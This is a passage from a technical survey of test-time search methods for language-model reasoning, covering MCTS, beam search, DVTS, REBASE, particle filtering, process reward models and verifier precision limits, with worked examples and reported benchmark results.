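Selection has to balance steps that have done well against steps that the search has hardly tried. A common rule, called UCT, picks the child with the largest value of

average score + c × √(ln(visits to parent) / visits to child),

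where c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose step A has eight visits and an average of 0.70, step B has two visits and an average of 0.60, and their parent has ten visits. With c = 0.5, A gets 0.70 + 0.27 = 0.97 and B gets 0.60 + 0.54 = 1.14, so the search goes to B. If that visit returns a score of 0.30, B's average drops to 0.50 and its total to 0.95, and the search goes back to A. With c = 0.1 it would have stayed with A from the start. Kim, Lee and colleagues use a variant that also multiplies the exploration term by the probability the generator gave to the step.

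Snell and colleagues argue that lookahead search largely represents MCTS at inference time, though they did not run MCTS itself. They say the random exploration in MCTS mainly serves to learn a value function. Once the PRM is trained and frozen, there is nothing left to learn, so the search should exploit the PRM's scores. Removing the random elements from MCTS leaves a search that judges steps by simulating ahead, as lookahead search does.

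The argument holds for learning, but exploration also protects against a verifier's mistakes. If a frozen PRM scores a step too low, MCTS can return to that step when the alternatives turn out badly, whereas lookahead search has already discarded it. A poor result for lookahead is therefore only weak evidence against MCTS.

### The first comparison at equal cost

Snell and colleagues tested these methods on the same 500 MATH problems as Lightman and colleagues, with Google's PaLM 2-S* as the generator. They first trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily found wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly. They suspected that the labels suited PaLM 2-S* poorly because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset. They switched to the completion-counting method of *Math-Shepherd*, using completions from PaLM 2-S*, so their PRM is a value function for that model.

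They then compared best-of-N, beam search with both settings of M, and lookahead search with k = 1 and k = 3, at budgets of up to 256 samples. At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst for the compute it used.

Every method used weighted best-of-N to choose the final answer, so the differences come from the candidates each search produced. Snell and colleagues attribute beam search's decline to verifier exploitation, citing degenerate solutions with high scores. Wider beam search also hurt on easy problems but helped on harder ones, a difference that is not visible in the averages. Snell and colleagues attribute lookahead's results to its extra compute and its stronger bias towards whatever the PRM overrates. A comparison at equal compute can't separate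 these two explanations, but one at equal N would help, because lookahead would then lose to beam search only if the simulated scores were misleading.

This result came from one generator, one PRM and one benchmark. Even so, the finding that beam search wins at small budgets and loses at large ones became a standard reference point. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still recommends beam search for hard questions on low budgets.

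### How often to consult the verifier

Every method so far runs the PRM after each step, but step boundaries are a convention and not necessarily the best points to check. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much a small PRM's scores changed as solutions progressed. Over two steps, more than half of the changes were smaller than 1% of the score range, so many checks added almost no information.

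Their method, VG-Search, adds a granularity parameter g, the number of steps between checks. It keeps B₁ survivors and branches each in B₂ ways:

1. The PRM scores B₁ × B₂ partial solutions, and the program keeps the best B₁.
2. The generator extends each survivor by g − 1 steps without any check.
3. The generator writes B₂ alternative next steps for each survivor, and the program returns to the first stage.

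With g = 1 there is no unchecked stretch, and the method is ordinary beam search. For solutions of L steps, the generator writes about B₁ × (g − 1 + B₂) × L/g steps and the verifier gives B₁ × B₂ × L/g scores. For 16 survivors, four branches and 12-step solutions, this gives:

| g | Steps generated | Scores from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 768 |
| 2 | 480 | 384 |
| 3 | 384 | 256 |
| 4 | 336 | 192 |

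The method generates less text because it prunes before the unchecked stretch, so only 16 of the 64 partial solutions go through it. Chen, Lu and colleagues say that setting g to the length of a whole solution turns the method into best-of-N. But by their formula, the method would generate only about B₁ full solutions at that setting, while their best-of-N baseline generates B₁ × B₂.

The best value of g depended on the generator. With the strong Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, checking every third step reached about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the compute that checking every step needed to reach 87.5%. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did best with a check at every step, presumably because it made mistakes sooner. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a larger verifier, g = 2 helped but g = 4 was too sparse.

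Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent PRM checks, but on the still harder AIME problems, sparser checks tended to do better at medium and large budgets. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that the PRM may be less reliable on AIME, in which case consulting it less often would do less harm.

They then chose g separately for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 other MATH problems. These are the results on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, for the version that aims for the highest accuracy:

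| Samples | Best-of-N | Beam search | VG-Search | VG-Search's compute relative to beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 59% |

The paper's headline gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from choosing g on the test problems. With g chosen on the other 250 problems, the largest gain is 3.2 points. The lead over the best competing method, a form of beam search that splits the budget among separate trees, is between 0.4 and 0.9 points, or two to five problems out of 500. The method also relied on MATH's difficulty labels, which users' questions don't have. The reduction in compute is the more reliable result, since it follows from the arithmetic of the search and didn't lower accuracy here.

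### A study that favours tree search

Chen, Wang and colleagues reached a different ranking in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026). They built PRMs from Qwen2.5 models and compared search methods on math problems from PRM800K and MATH-500. As the number of generations per question grew, MCTS did best, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N led at first because it is simple and fast, but MCTS overtook it once there was enough time. They recommend MCTS when compute is abundant and best-of-N when it is limited.

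The search comparison covers only mathematics, despite the paper's title. In the code experiments, the PRMs ranked finished programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 14.2% with one attempt and 15.6% with a majority vote over eight. A PRM trained on mathematics raised this to 22.6%, and one trained on code raised it to 18.7%. But on BigCodeBench with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, both PRMs did slightly worse than a majority vote. These results give some evidence of how far a PRM's judgement transfers to other subjects, but they don't test whether it can guide a model as it writes a program.

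### Why the findings seem to conflict

Snell and colleagues tested lookahead search, while Chen, Wang and colleagues tested real MCTS. This difference can't fully explain their conflicting results, because the studies also disagree about beam search. At large budgets, beam search often fell below best-of-N in Snell and colleagues' experiments but stayed above it in the AAAI study. In the VG-Search experiments, beam search was slightly behind best-of-N at 64 samples and ahead at 128 and 256, which reverses the pattern that Snell and colleagues found.

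The verifiers are a more likely cause. Snell and colleagues trained theirs on estimates from completions, which have the label errors described earlier. Chen, Wang and colleagues kept a training example only when different language models agreed on where the error was, and they built PRMs with up to 72 billion parameters. A search that relies more on the scores gains more from this kind of improvement. The survey that recommends beam search for low budgets advises using MCTS only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate.

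*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives a sense of how much the verifier matters. Its experiment used Llama-3.1-8B as the generator on three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. Replacing a specialised 7-billion-parameter PRM with Llama-3.1-8B itself as the judge lowered the average accuracy of best-of-N, beam search and MCTS by about 14 points each. With either verifier, the three methods were within three points of one another.

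The studies also measure compute differently. Snell and colleagues count every simulated step in lookahead search. The AAAI study counts generations per question, though its timing results show that the ranking changes with a different unit. Xu and colleagues show that the number of candidates can be a poor measure of compute. They had each method aim for up to 16 complete solutions per problem and recorded all the tokens the generator wrote, including those in discarded branches. In this table, accuracy is the average over four benchmarks, and tokens are relative to best-of-N.

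| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens | Qwen3-8B | Tokens | Qwen3-14B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54.3% | 100% | 30.7% | 100% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 69% | 34.4% | 125% | 40.7% | 132% |
| MCTS | 56.1% | 430% | 35.0% | 281% | 41.2% | 317% |

MCTS beats best-of-N for all three generators when both use the same number of candidates, but it uses about three to four times as many tokens. It is never more than 0.6 points ahead of beam search, which uses far fewer tokens. The Qwen3 models were tested on harder benchmarks, so accuracy isn't comparable between generators.

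In tests by Kim, Lee and colleagues, by contrast, MCTS used fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate on MATH-500, at 75.3% against 72.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 88.3% against 87.1% with Qwen2.5-14B. The size of their beam search probably explains this. They compared 12 MCTS rollouts (passes through the four stages) with a beam of 8, and they say the compute their beam search needs grows with the square of the beam size. This suggests about eight continuations for each of eight survivors, or 64 new steps per round, which is N = 64 in Snell and colleagues' notation. Xu and colleagues' beam search was set to produce 16 solutions and needed correspondingly less compute.

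A single search with standard MCTS is slow because each rollout depends on the updated scores from the one before, so rollouts can't run in parallel. Best-of-N can generate all its solutions at once, which gives it an advantage when someone is waiting for an answer. The speed ranking can change again on a busy server. Kim, Lee and colleagues found the longest delays with beam search, because each request used so much of the hardware that others had to queue.

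These results don't show that either tree search or beam search is better in general. With a good verifier and ample tokens and time, MCTS is slightly more accurate, but there is little reason to prefer it once all the tokens it uses are counted.

### Search on newer models

The results from Snell and colleagues, VG-Search, the AAAI study, and Kim, Lee and colleagues all come from generators released in 2024 or earlier, regardless of when the paper appeared. Newer generators make fewer simple errors, and many write reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, which makes the search tree harder to manage and a step harder to define.

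Xu and colleagues use Qwen3 models from 2025. Their main proposal, Width-Limited Tree Search, limits the size of the search tree. With four branches at every step, a full tree has about a million nodes at depth ten. Their method keeps the selection and backing-up stages of MCTS but allows at most W partial solutions at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search may extend only partial solutions at that depth or deeper. For a depth limit D and N finished solutions, the basic version generates at most W × D + N nodes.

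With two additions, one that forces variety and one that stops when answers agree, the method averaged 45.7% with Qwen3-14B and used fewer tokens than beam search, which averaged 40.7%. The width limit alone reached 41.7% with less than half of beam search's tokens, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the additions. The token counts cover only the generator. They leave out the large amount of computation spent running the verifier, the same Qwen3 model in thinking mode, at every step.

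Xu and colleagues also offer evidence that going back to an earlier step matters. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, about one in six solved cases reached a wrong final answer before a correct one. But best-of-N also goes on to other candidates after a wrong one, so this doesn't show that going back was necessary.

The quality of the verifier still matters with newer generators. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), beam search with Qwen3-1.7B kept four partial solutions at each step and sampled up to twelve continuations of each. With twelve continuations, a 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on both step and outcome information beat one trained only on outcomes by 4.9 points on MATH-500. A PRM trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

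In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) adapted beam search to models that write long reasoning chains. Their system, Gambit, runs 256 chains at once. Early scores are unreliable, so a chain can't branch until it is 12,000 tokens long. Every 200 tokens, the system deletes the 16 chains with the lowest average scores and starts 16 new branches from the best eligible ones. The scorer is a small network that takes the generator's hidden states as input, so it needs much less compute than a normal PRM.

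With Qwen3-4B-Thinking on problems from the 2024 HMMT, a hard mathematics competition, Gambit reached 65.0%, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 256 complete chains, and used 61% fewer tokens. Most of the improvement came from stopping bad chains, because using the same scorer to delete chains without starting new ones reached 61.7%. Across all the models and benchmarks, branching added at most 3.3 points to deletion alone, which is one problem on the 30-problem AIME.

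*VERITAS* (2026) tests guided search on formal theorem proving with two generators released in 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. After five independent attempts at each theorem, search with feedback from the proof checker raised the share proved by GPT-6 Luna by 21.7 points, to 82.8%. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 86.9%, and the gap between the two models narrowed from 10.6 points to 4.1. A baseline without verifier feedback proved at most four more theorems than the five independent attempts had, which suggests that most of the gain came from the feedback. But a proof checker doesn't accept false proofs, so the search can't succeed by exploiting verifier errors, as it can with a learned PRM.

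## How pruning reduces variety and how to preserve it

Beam search finishes with N solutions, but they are rarely N different attempts. With N = 16 and M = 4, the generator writes sixteen first steps and the program keeps four, so every later candidate descends from at most four first steps. In the example from the previous section, three of the four candidates kept in the second round continued Q and one continued P, which leaves two first steps. After a few more rounds, all the candidates often descend from the same first step.

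Pruning would reduce variety even if the PRM's scores were random. Any two survivors of a round would then share a parent with probability (M − 1)/(N − 1), which is 3/15 or 20% here. The chance that they still trace back to different first steps is 80% after one further round, 33% after five and 11% after ten. Real scores usually speed up this loss. The PRM scores each partial solution as a whole, and siblings differ only in their last step, so one highly rated step tends to raise the scores of all its continuations. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) reports from inspecting search trees that when a single step got a high score, the whole tree collapsed onto it.

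This loss of variety matters because the surviving opening may be wrong. If a usable partial solution survives each round of pruning with probability 0.97, it survives ten rounds with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, and twenty rounds with probability 0.54. A search that holds several unrelated usable partial solutions can lose one and still succeed, but a search that has converged on one opening fails if that opening is wrong. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which a PRM scored the first step of a correct solution below the first step of a wrong one, so a search with room for only one of them would have dropped the correct solution immediately.

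### What near-duplicates cost

Solutions that share most of their steps tend to succeed or fail together. If each of sixteen independent candidates has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 56%. If the sixteen are four groups of near-copies, and each group succeeds or fails as a unit, the chance is 18.5%. To reach 56%, the search would have to raise each group's chance of success from 5% to about 19%. Guided search does raise it, which is why beam search can outperform independent sampling despite the duplication. But part of the gain only makes up for lost variety.

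Pruning also makes the final vote less reliable, because the candidates' mistakes are no longer independent. If all sixteen inherit the same false line, they may all give the same wrong answer, and weighted best-of-N then adds up sixteen scores for what is in effect one attempt.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of variety. It defined variety as 1 minus the average ROUGE-L similarity between finished solutions to the same problem. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. On 100 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, variety was 0.487 for independent samples and 0.147 for beam search guided by step-correctness scores, while coverage was 80% and 78%, respectively. On OlympiadBench, a harder set, variety fell from 0.551 to 0.177 and coverage from 46% to 43%. Coverage differences of two or three problems in 100 could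 be chance, but a guided search should have found more correct solutions. Word overlap is an imperfect measure of variety, since two solutions can make the same mistake in different words.

### Independent subtrees

The simplest remedy is to stop the branches from competing. Hugging Face's method, Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS), works as follows:

1. The program divides the N first steps into N/M separate subtrees of M steps each.
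2. Within each subtree, it keeps the step with the highest PRM score.
3. The generator writes M continuations of that step, and the program again keeps the best one.
4. The program repeats the third stage until the solutions are complete.

With N = 16 and M = 4, DVTS searches four subtrees, and the generator writes sixteen steps per round, the same number as in beam search. If P, Q, R and S had been the best first steps of the four subtrees, DVTS would have kept the best continuation of each, with scores of 0.93, 0.95, 0.72 and 0.85, whereas beam search dropped R and S.

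DVTS can't move compute from a bad subtree to a good one. If R starts with a false line, DVTS still uses a quarter of its compute to finish it. Its search within each subtree is also greedier than beam search, because only one partial solution survives each round. Suppose this lowers a usable partial solution's chance of survival from 0.97 to 0.90 per round. The chance that a single subtree still has it after ten rounds is then 0.35. But if all four subtrees began with a usable step and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one still has a usable solution is 0.82, higher than the 0.74 for a single search at 0.97 per round.

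In Hugging Face's tests of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, with budgets from 1 to 256 solutions, beam search did better at small budgets and DVTS did better at large ones. Despite its loss of variety, beam search with 16 solutions matched, on average, the accuracy of best-of-N with 256.

Puri and colleagues ran beam search and DVTS at a budget of 32 with three Qwen generators. DVTS scored 0.4 points higher than beam search with one generator, 0.2 lower with another and 2.3 lower with the third. So 32 solutions may be too few for separate subtrees to help, at least with a PRM as good as the one they used, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

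### Sharing out continuations by score

Beam search gives every survivor the same number of continuations and a partial solution just below the cut-off none. REBASE (short for "reward balanced search"), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced, replaces the cut-off with a sliding scale. The generator writes N first steps, and the PRM scores them. Partial solution j, with score R_j, then gets

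W_j = Round( B × exp(R_j / T) / Σ_k exp(R_k / T) )

continuations. B is the remaining budget, which starts at N and falls by one whenever a solution is complete, and the sum runs over all partial solutions at the same depth. T is a temperature that sets how strongly the method favours high scores. The process ends with about N finished solutions, and a weighted vote picks the answer.

This table shows how many continuations eight partial solutions would get with B = 8, compared with beam search that keeps the best two.

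| PRM score | Beam search, M = 4 | REBASE, T = 0.05 | REBASE, T = 0.2 | REBASE, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In REBASE, every partial solution gets one continuation at T = 1, which is independent sampling, while at T = 0.05 the highest-scoring one gets most of the budget. REBASE therefore preserves variety only if T suits the spread of the PRM's scores, and rounding still permanently removes low-scoring partial solutions.

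Wu and colleagues tested REBASE on MATH-500 with a 34-billion-parameter PRM, using weighted voting for both methods.

| Generator | Independent samples | Accuracy | REBASE samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 256 | 42.8% | 32 | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | 256 | 45.5% | 32 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | 64 | 46.7% | 32 | 49.2% |

By Wu and colleagues' count, REBASE with the 7B models used between a sixth and a seventh of the compute that independent sampling used. The count seems to leave out the PRM, because compute per sample grows in proportion to the generator's size alone. Including the PRM would probably not reverse the result, since it also had to score all 256 independent solutions. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Wu and colleagues compared REBASE with independent sampling and MCTS but not with beam search. Their results therefore show that guidance helped but don't establish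 that REBASE's sliding scale was better than beam search's cut-off.

Particle filtering shares out continuations at random. Statisticians developed it to track a hidden state from noisy observations. Puri and colleagues treat each partial solution as a "particle" and the PRM's score as a noisy observation of whether the solution is acceptable so far. In each round, the generator extends every particle by one step, and the program multiplies the particle's weight by the new PRM score. It then draws N particles with replacement, picking particle i in each draw with probability

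exp(w_i) / Σ_k exp(w_k),

where w_i is the particle's weight. The particles it draws, including repeats, form the next generation.

If the eight scores in the table are the weights after the first step, the values of exp(w) run from 2.59 to 1.11 and add up to 15.54, so each draw picks the top particle with probability 16.6% and the bottom one with probability 7.1%. Eight draws might produce 2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1 copies, from the highest score to the lowest, which would drop the particle that scored 0.80 and keep the one that scored 0.10. In any set of eight draws, the top particle has a 23% chance of disappearing and the bottom one has a 45% chance of surviving.

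These are the same shares that REBASE computes at T = 1, but a random draw replaces the rounding, so any partial solution can survive or be dropped, whatever its score. The draw itself also reduces variety somewhat. Even with eight equal weights, only about five different particles survive a round on average.

Puri and colleagues prove that the weighted particles give an unbiased estimate of expected accuracy, where the expectation is over a distribution that weights solutions by the generator's probabilities and the PRM's scores. If the PRM is wrong, the method samples from the wrong distribution, and the proof doesn't correct for this.

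These are their results with a budget of 32. An outcome-style use of the same PRM chose the final answer.

| Generator | Weighted best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 69.2% | 76.2% | 76.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 82.6% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 5 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

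The paper's headline claim, that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times faster than other search methods, comes from comparisons with DVTS. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, DVTS needed a budget of 128 to match particle filtering with a budget of 8. Particle filtering's lead over beam search on MATH-500 is smaller, and it shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.8 as the generator gets stronger. Outside mathematics, with Llama-3.1-8B and the same PRM, particle filtering scored 84.2% on 325 chemistry questions with 32 particles, compared with 80.5% for beam search. On 150 finance questions with 8 particles, it scored 70.3%, compared with 67.3% for beam search.

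Particle filtering can also converge too early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that overconfident PRM scores leave the filter with copies of a few particles, and that this loss of variety is associated with lower accuracy. How soon this happens depends on the scale of the weights. With weights between 0 and 1, the formula can favour one particle over another by a factor of at most 2.7. With the log-odds of the scores as weights, a particle scored 0.99 would be 11 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.90. The paper's first remedy monitors the variety of the particles and softens the resampling when it runs low. The second also adjusts each particle's weight according to the predicted quality of its next step, a short form of lookahead.

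Dividing the particles into groups may also help. In a test on 100 MATH problems with Llama-3.2-1B, Puri and colleagues found that several groups of 16 particles made better use of a growing budget than one large group. DVTS also divides the search into groups, but this method uses a softer selection rule within each group.

### Rewarding progress

DVTS, REBASE and particle filtering change how the search uses the scores, while Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) change what the scores measure in *Rewarding Progress*. They argue that a value function mixes up how good a step is with how good the position was before it. In their example, the beam has room for two partial solutions. The generator has a 60% chance of success from position 1 and a 30% chance from position 2, and it writes three steps from each.

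| Step | Chance of success after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1b | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 1c | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2a | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 2b | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2c | 0.25 | −0.05 |

A search guided by the chance of success keeps 1c and 1a, even though 1a made the position worse. It drops 2a, the most useful step of the six. Position 2 then has no descendants. Adding progress to the score, with a weight α above 0.2, makes the search keep 1c and 2a.

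However, if the chances in the table were exact and the two continuations independent, keeping 1c and 1a would give an 86.5% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 85% for 1c and 2a, so the pure value function would be slightly better. Rewarding progress helps if the estimates contain errors that all descendants of position 1 share, or if a step that makes progress now tends to lead to more progress later. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the table.

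Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, called the prover, instead of the generator. On a hard problem, a weak generator fails from almost every position, so its own chance of success hardly changes from step to step. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere, so a step that merely restates the question looks as good as any other. They therefore look for a prover of intermediate strength, such as the generator with best-of-K selection. If the generator's chance rises from 2% to 5%, a prover that gets four attempts sees a rise from 8% to 19%, which is easier for a verifier to learn. With 32 attempts, a rise in the generator's chance from 30% to 50% is practically undetectable because the prover's chance is almost 100% in both cases.

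A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict this progress. In the search, each step's score is

(chance of success under the generator) + α × (progress under the prover),

and an outcome reward model picks the final answer from the finished candidates.

The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Beam search with PAVs was 8% to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, at budgets of up to 128. The paper puts the compute saving at 1.5 to 5 times in its abstract and 5 to 10 times in its results. This comparison changes both the verifier and the search method, but two others separate their effects better. Using a PAV only to rank finished solutions from the 9B model gained about 4% over the outcome model. Beam search with PAVs needed about an eighth of the compute of beam search guided only by the generator's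 chance of success. It also had higher coverage than that search and than independent sampling, as one would expect if rewarding progress preserves a wider variety of partial solutions.

For the 2B generator, a best-of-4 prover did better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. For the 27B generator, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself. So the method depends on finding a prover that suits the generator, and it needs training data from both. A PRM trained once on human step labels can at least be tried on any generator.

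### Weighing the generator against the verifier

The methods so far use the generator to propose steps and then rely on the verifier's scores to choose among them. Fadeeva and colleagues start from the distribution they would like to sample from. If P(y) is the generator's probability of writing solution y, and V(y) is the verifier's estimate that every step in it is correct, their target is

P(y) × V(y)^α, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

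With α = 0, the target distribution is the plain generator's. With α = 1 and an accurate verifier, it is the distribution of the generator's solutions given that they are correct. Higher values of α give the verifier more weight. To sample from this target one step at a time, the probability of each next step must be proportional to the product of three factors: the generator's probability for the step, the verifier's score for the step raised to the power α, and the expected value of the remaining steps' scores. Fadeeva and colleagues approximate the last factor with a second verifier, a value function.

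Their method, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC), builds each solution as follows:

1. The generator proposes one next step.
2. The program accepts it with probability w = (v × q)^α, where v is the step's correctness score and q is the estimated chance of success after it.
3. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to five in total.
4. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to w/(1 − w).
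5. The program repeats these stages until the solution is complete.

It builds five solutions independently and takes a majority vote. The generator's probabilities are taken into account automatically because it proposes more probable steps more often.

A step with v = 0.9 and q = 0.6 has w = 0.54 at α = 1. At α = 10, the setting with the best average result, w is only 0.002. The program then usually rejects all five proposals, and the fourth stage chooses one at random. This happened in 67% of steps at α = 10, and in 46% even at α = 1. The random choice favors higher scores. At α = 10, a proposal with v × q = 0.54 is about twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.50, whereas beam search would always take the higher score. In practice, VGSC resembles DVTS with five subtrees of five candidates, except that each choice is partly random.

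Fadeeva and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the step verifier, on two mathematics benchmarks and one each for science, common sense and logic puzzles.

| Method | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 76.5% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
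| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search, chance of success, majority vote | 79.0% | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Part of the lead comes from having two verifiers. When beam search with a majority vote used the product of both scores, it averaged 60.8%, so the sampling method accounts for about 2.3 points. With step correctness alone, the gap was larger, with 61.8% for the sampling method and 57.0% for beam search. In one example, beam search guided by correctness alone filled its solution with correct but pointless terms of a sequence, each scored 1.000, and never began the argument the problem needed. The weighted vote also improves, to 61.1%, if each solution's score is its lowest step score instead of the product.

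The solutions were more varied than those of beam search, at 0.277 on the 100 MATH problems. Coverage was 84%, second only to VGSC with α = 5, at 85%. However, the main comparison leaves out DVTS, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from random choices and how much from building the five solutions separately.

VGSC runs two large verifiers on every proposal, so it uses an estimated 290 trillion operations per problem, compared with 45 trillion for the majority vote over a similar number of tokens. It also requires choosing a value for α. The main results favour 10 to 20, but accuracy peaked at around 3 to 5 in a separate test on smaller samples. A high α magnifies the verifier's mistakes. By Fadeeva and colleagues' bound, if the verifier's score for a whole solution can be off by about 10%, the errors could shift up to 46% of the probability to the wrong solutions at α = 10.

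### When variety is worth its cost

Small budgets leave little variety to protect. With N = 4 and M = 4, DVTS has a single subtree and is a greedy beam search. Spreading four attempts over four openings gives none of them any guidance, which fits Hugging Face's finding that beam search did better at small budgets. Methods that keep openings separate become more attractive as the budget grows, because each additional near-copy of the leading solution adds less. Particle filtering and REBASE don't need a fixed number of subtrees, so they are easier to use at intermediate budgets.

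The quality of the verifier matters at least as much. The step verifier in the VGSC experiments was trained on MATH problems, and on MATH-500 VGSC was only one point ahead of the best beam search. On the science and common-sense questions, which were further from the verifier's training data, it led by 3.7 and 4.6 points. An accurate verifier rarely prunes the wrong branch, so protecting against pruning mistakes helps less. But variety during the search doesn't help much if the verifier is misleading. One test question asked whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property", which it would, by alphabetical order. The verifier scored solutions higher if they looked for a connection in meaning, so VGSC chose the wrong answer, while a majority vote over unguided samples was right.

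Preserving a rare correct solution is also useless if the final selection rejects it. In *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, Hong, Yu and Pan (2026) took the MATH-500 problems that a generator trained with reinforcement learning failed to solve in 16 attempts, and sampled solutions from the original generator, which were occasionally correct. Picking one of these solutions at random gave a correct answer 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for standard verifiers. They then trained a verifier to match each partial solution's score to the combined scores of its recorded continuations, with 10 for a correct ending and 0.1 for a wrong one. One successful continuation is therefore enough to give a partial solution a high score, even if others fail. This verifier selected a correct solution 6.9% of the time, which is still low, but the improvement suggests that a search designed for variety needs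 a verifier that gives high scores to unusual correct solutions.

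## Why accuracy can stall or fall as more candidates are searched

A wider search finds more correct candidates, but it also finds more wrong ones that the verifier rates highly. Accuracy rises and then levels off if the program picks at random among the candidates the verifier accepts. If it picks the highest-scoring candidate instead, accuracy can also peak and then fall, sometimes below that of a single attempt.

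### The precision ceiling

Some verifiers only accept or reject. Unit tests work this way, and so does a PRM with a fixed cut-off for the lowest step score. On a given problem, three numbers then determine accuracy:

- p is the solve rate, the chance that a candidate is correct.
- τ is the true positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate.
- f is the false positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

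A candidate is correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a program that samples N independent candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Its chance of success is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. A random pick among the accepted candidates is correct with that probability, however many there are. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. Extra samples raise only the second factor, so once the verifier has accepted one candidate, further sampling on that problem does not raise the chance of a correct answer. As N grows, accuracy approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

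The table shows this for τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, on a problem of medium difficulty and a hard one.

| N | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Accuracy, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Accuracy, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 19% | 13% |
| 8 | 94% | 65% | 34% | 17% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 56% | 19% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 66% | 96% | 19% |

With one sample, accuracy on the first problem is 27% instead of 30% because the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct candidates. By N = 16, a correct candidate is almost always available, but the program submits a wrong one about a third of the time. On the hard problem, accuracy never exceeds 19%.

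Odds make the difference between the two problems easier to see. Among accepted candidates, the odds of being correct are

p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

The verifier multiplies the generator's odds by τ/f, here 4.5. That turns odds of 3 to 7 into roughly 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 into only about 1 to 4. To reach a ceiling of 90%, the false positive rate must be at most 4.3% on the first problem and 0.5% on the second. Verifiers therefore need to be most accurate on hard problems, where extra samples also add most to coverage.

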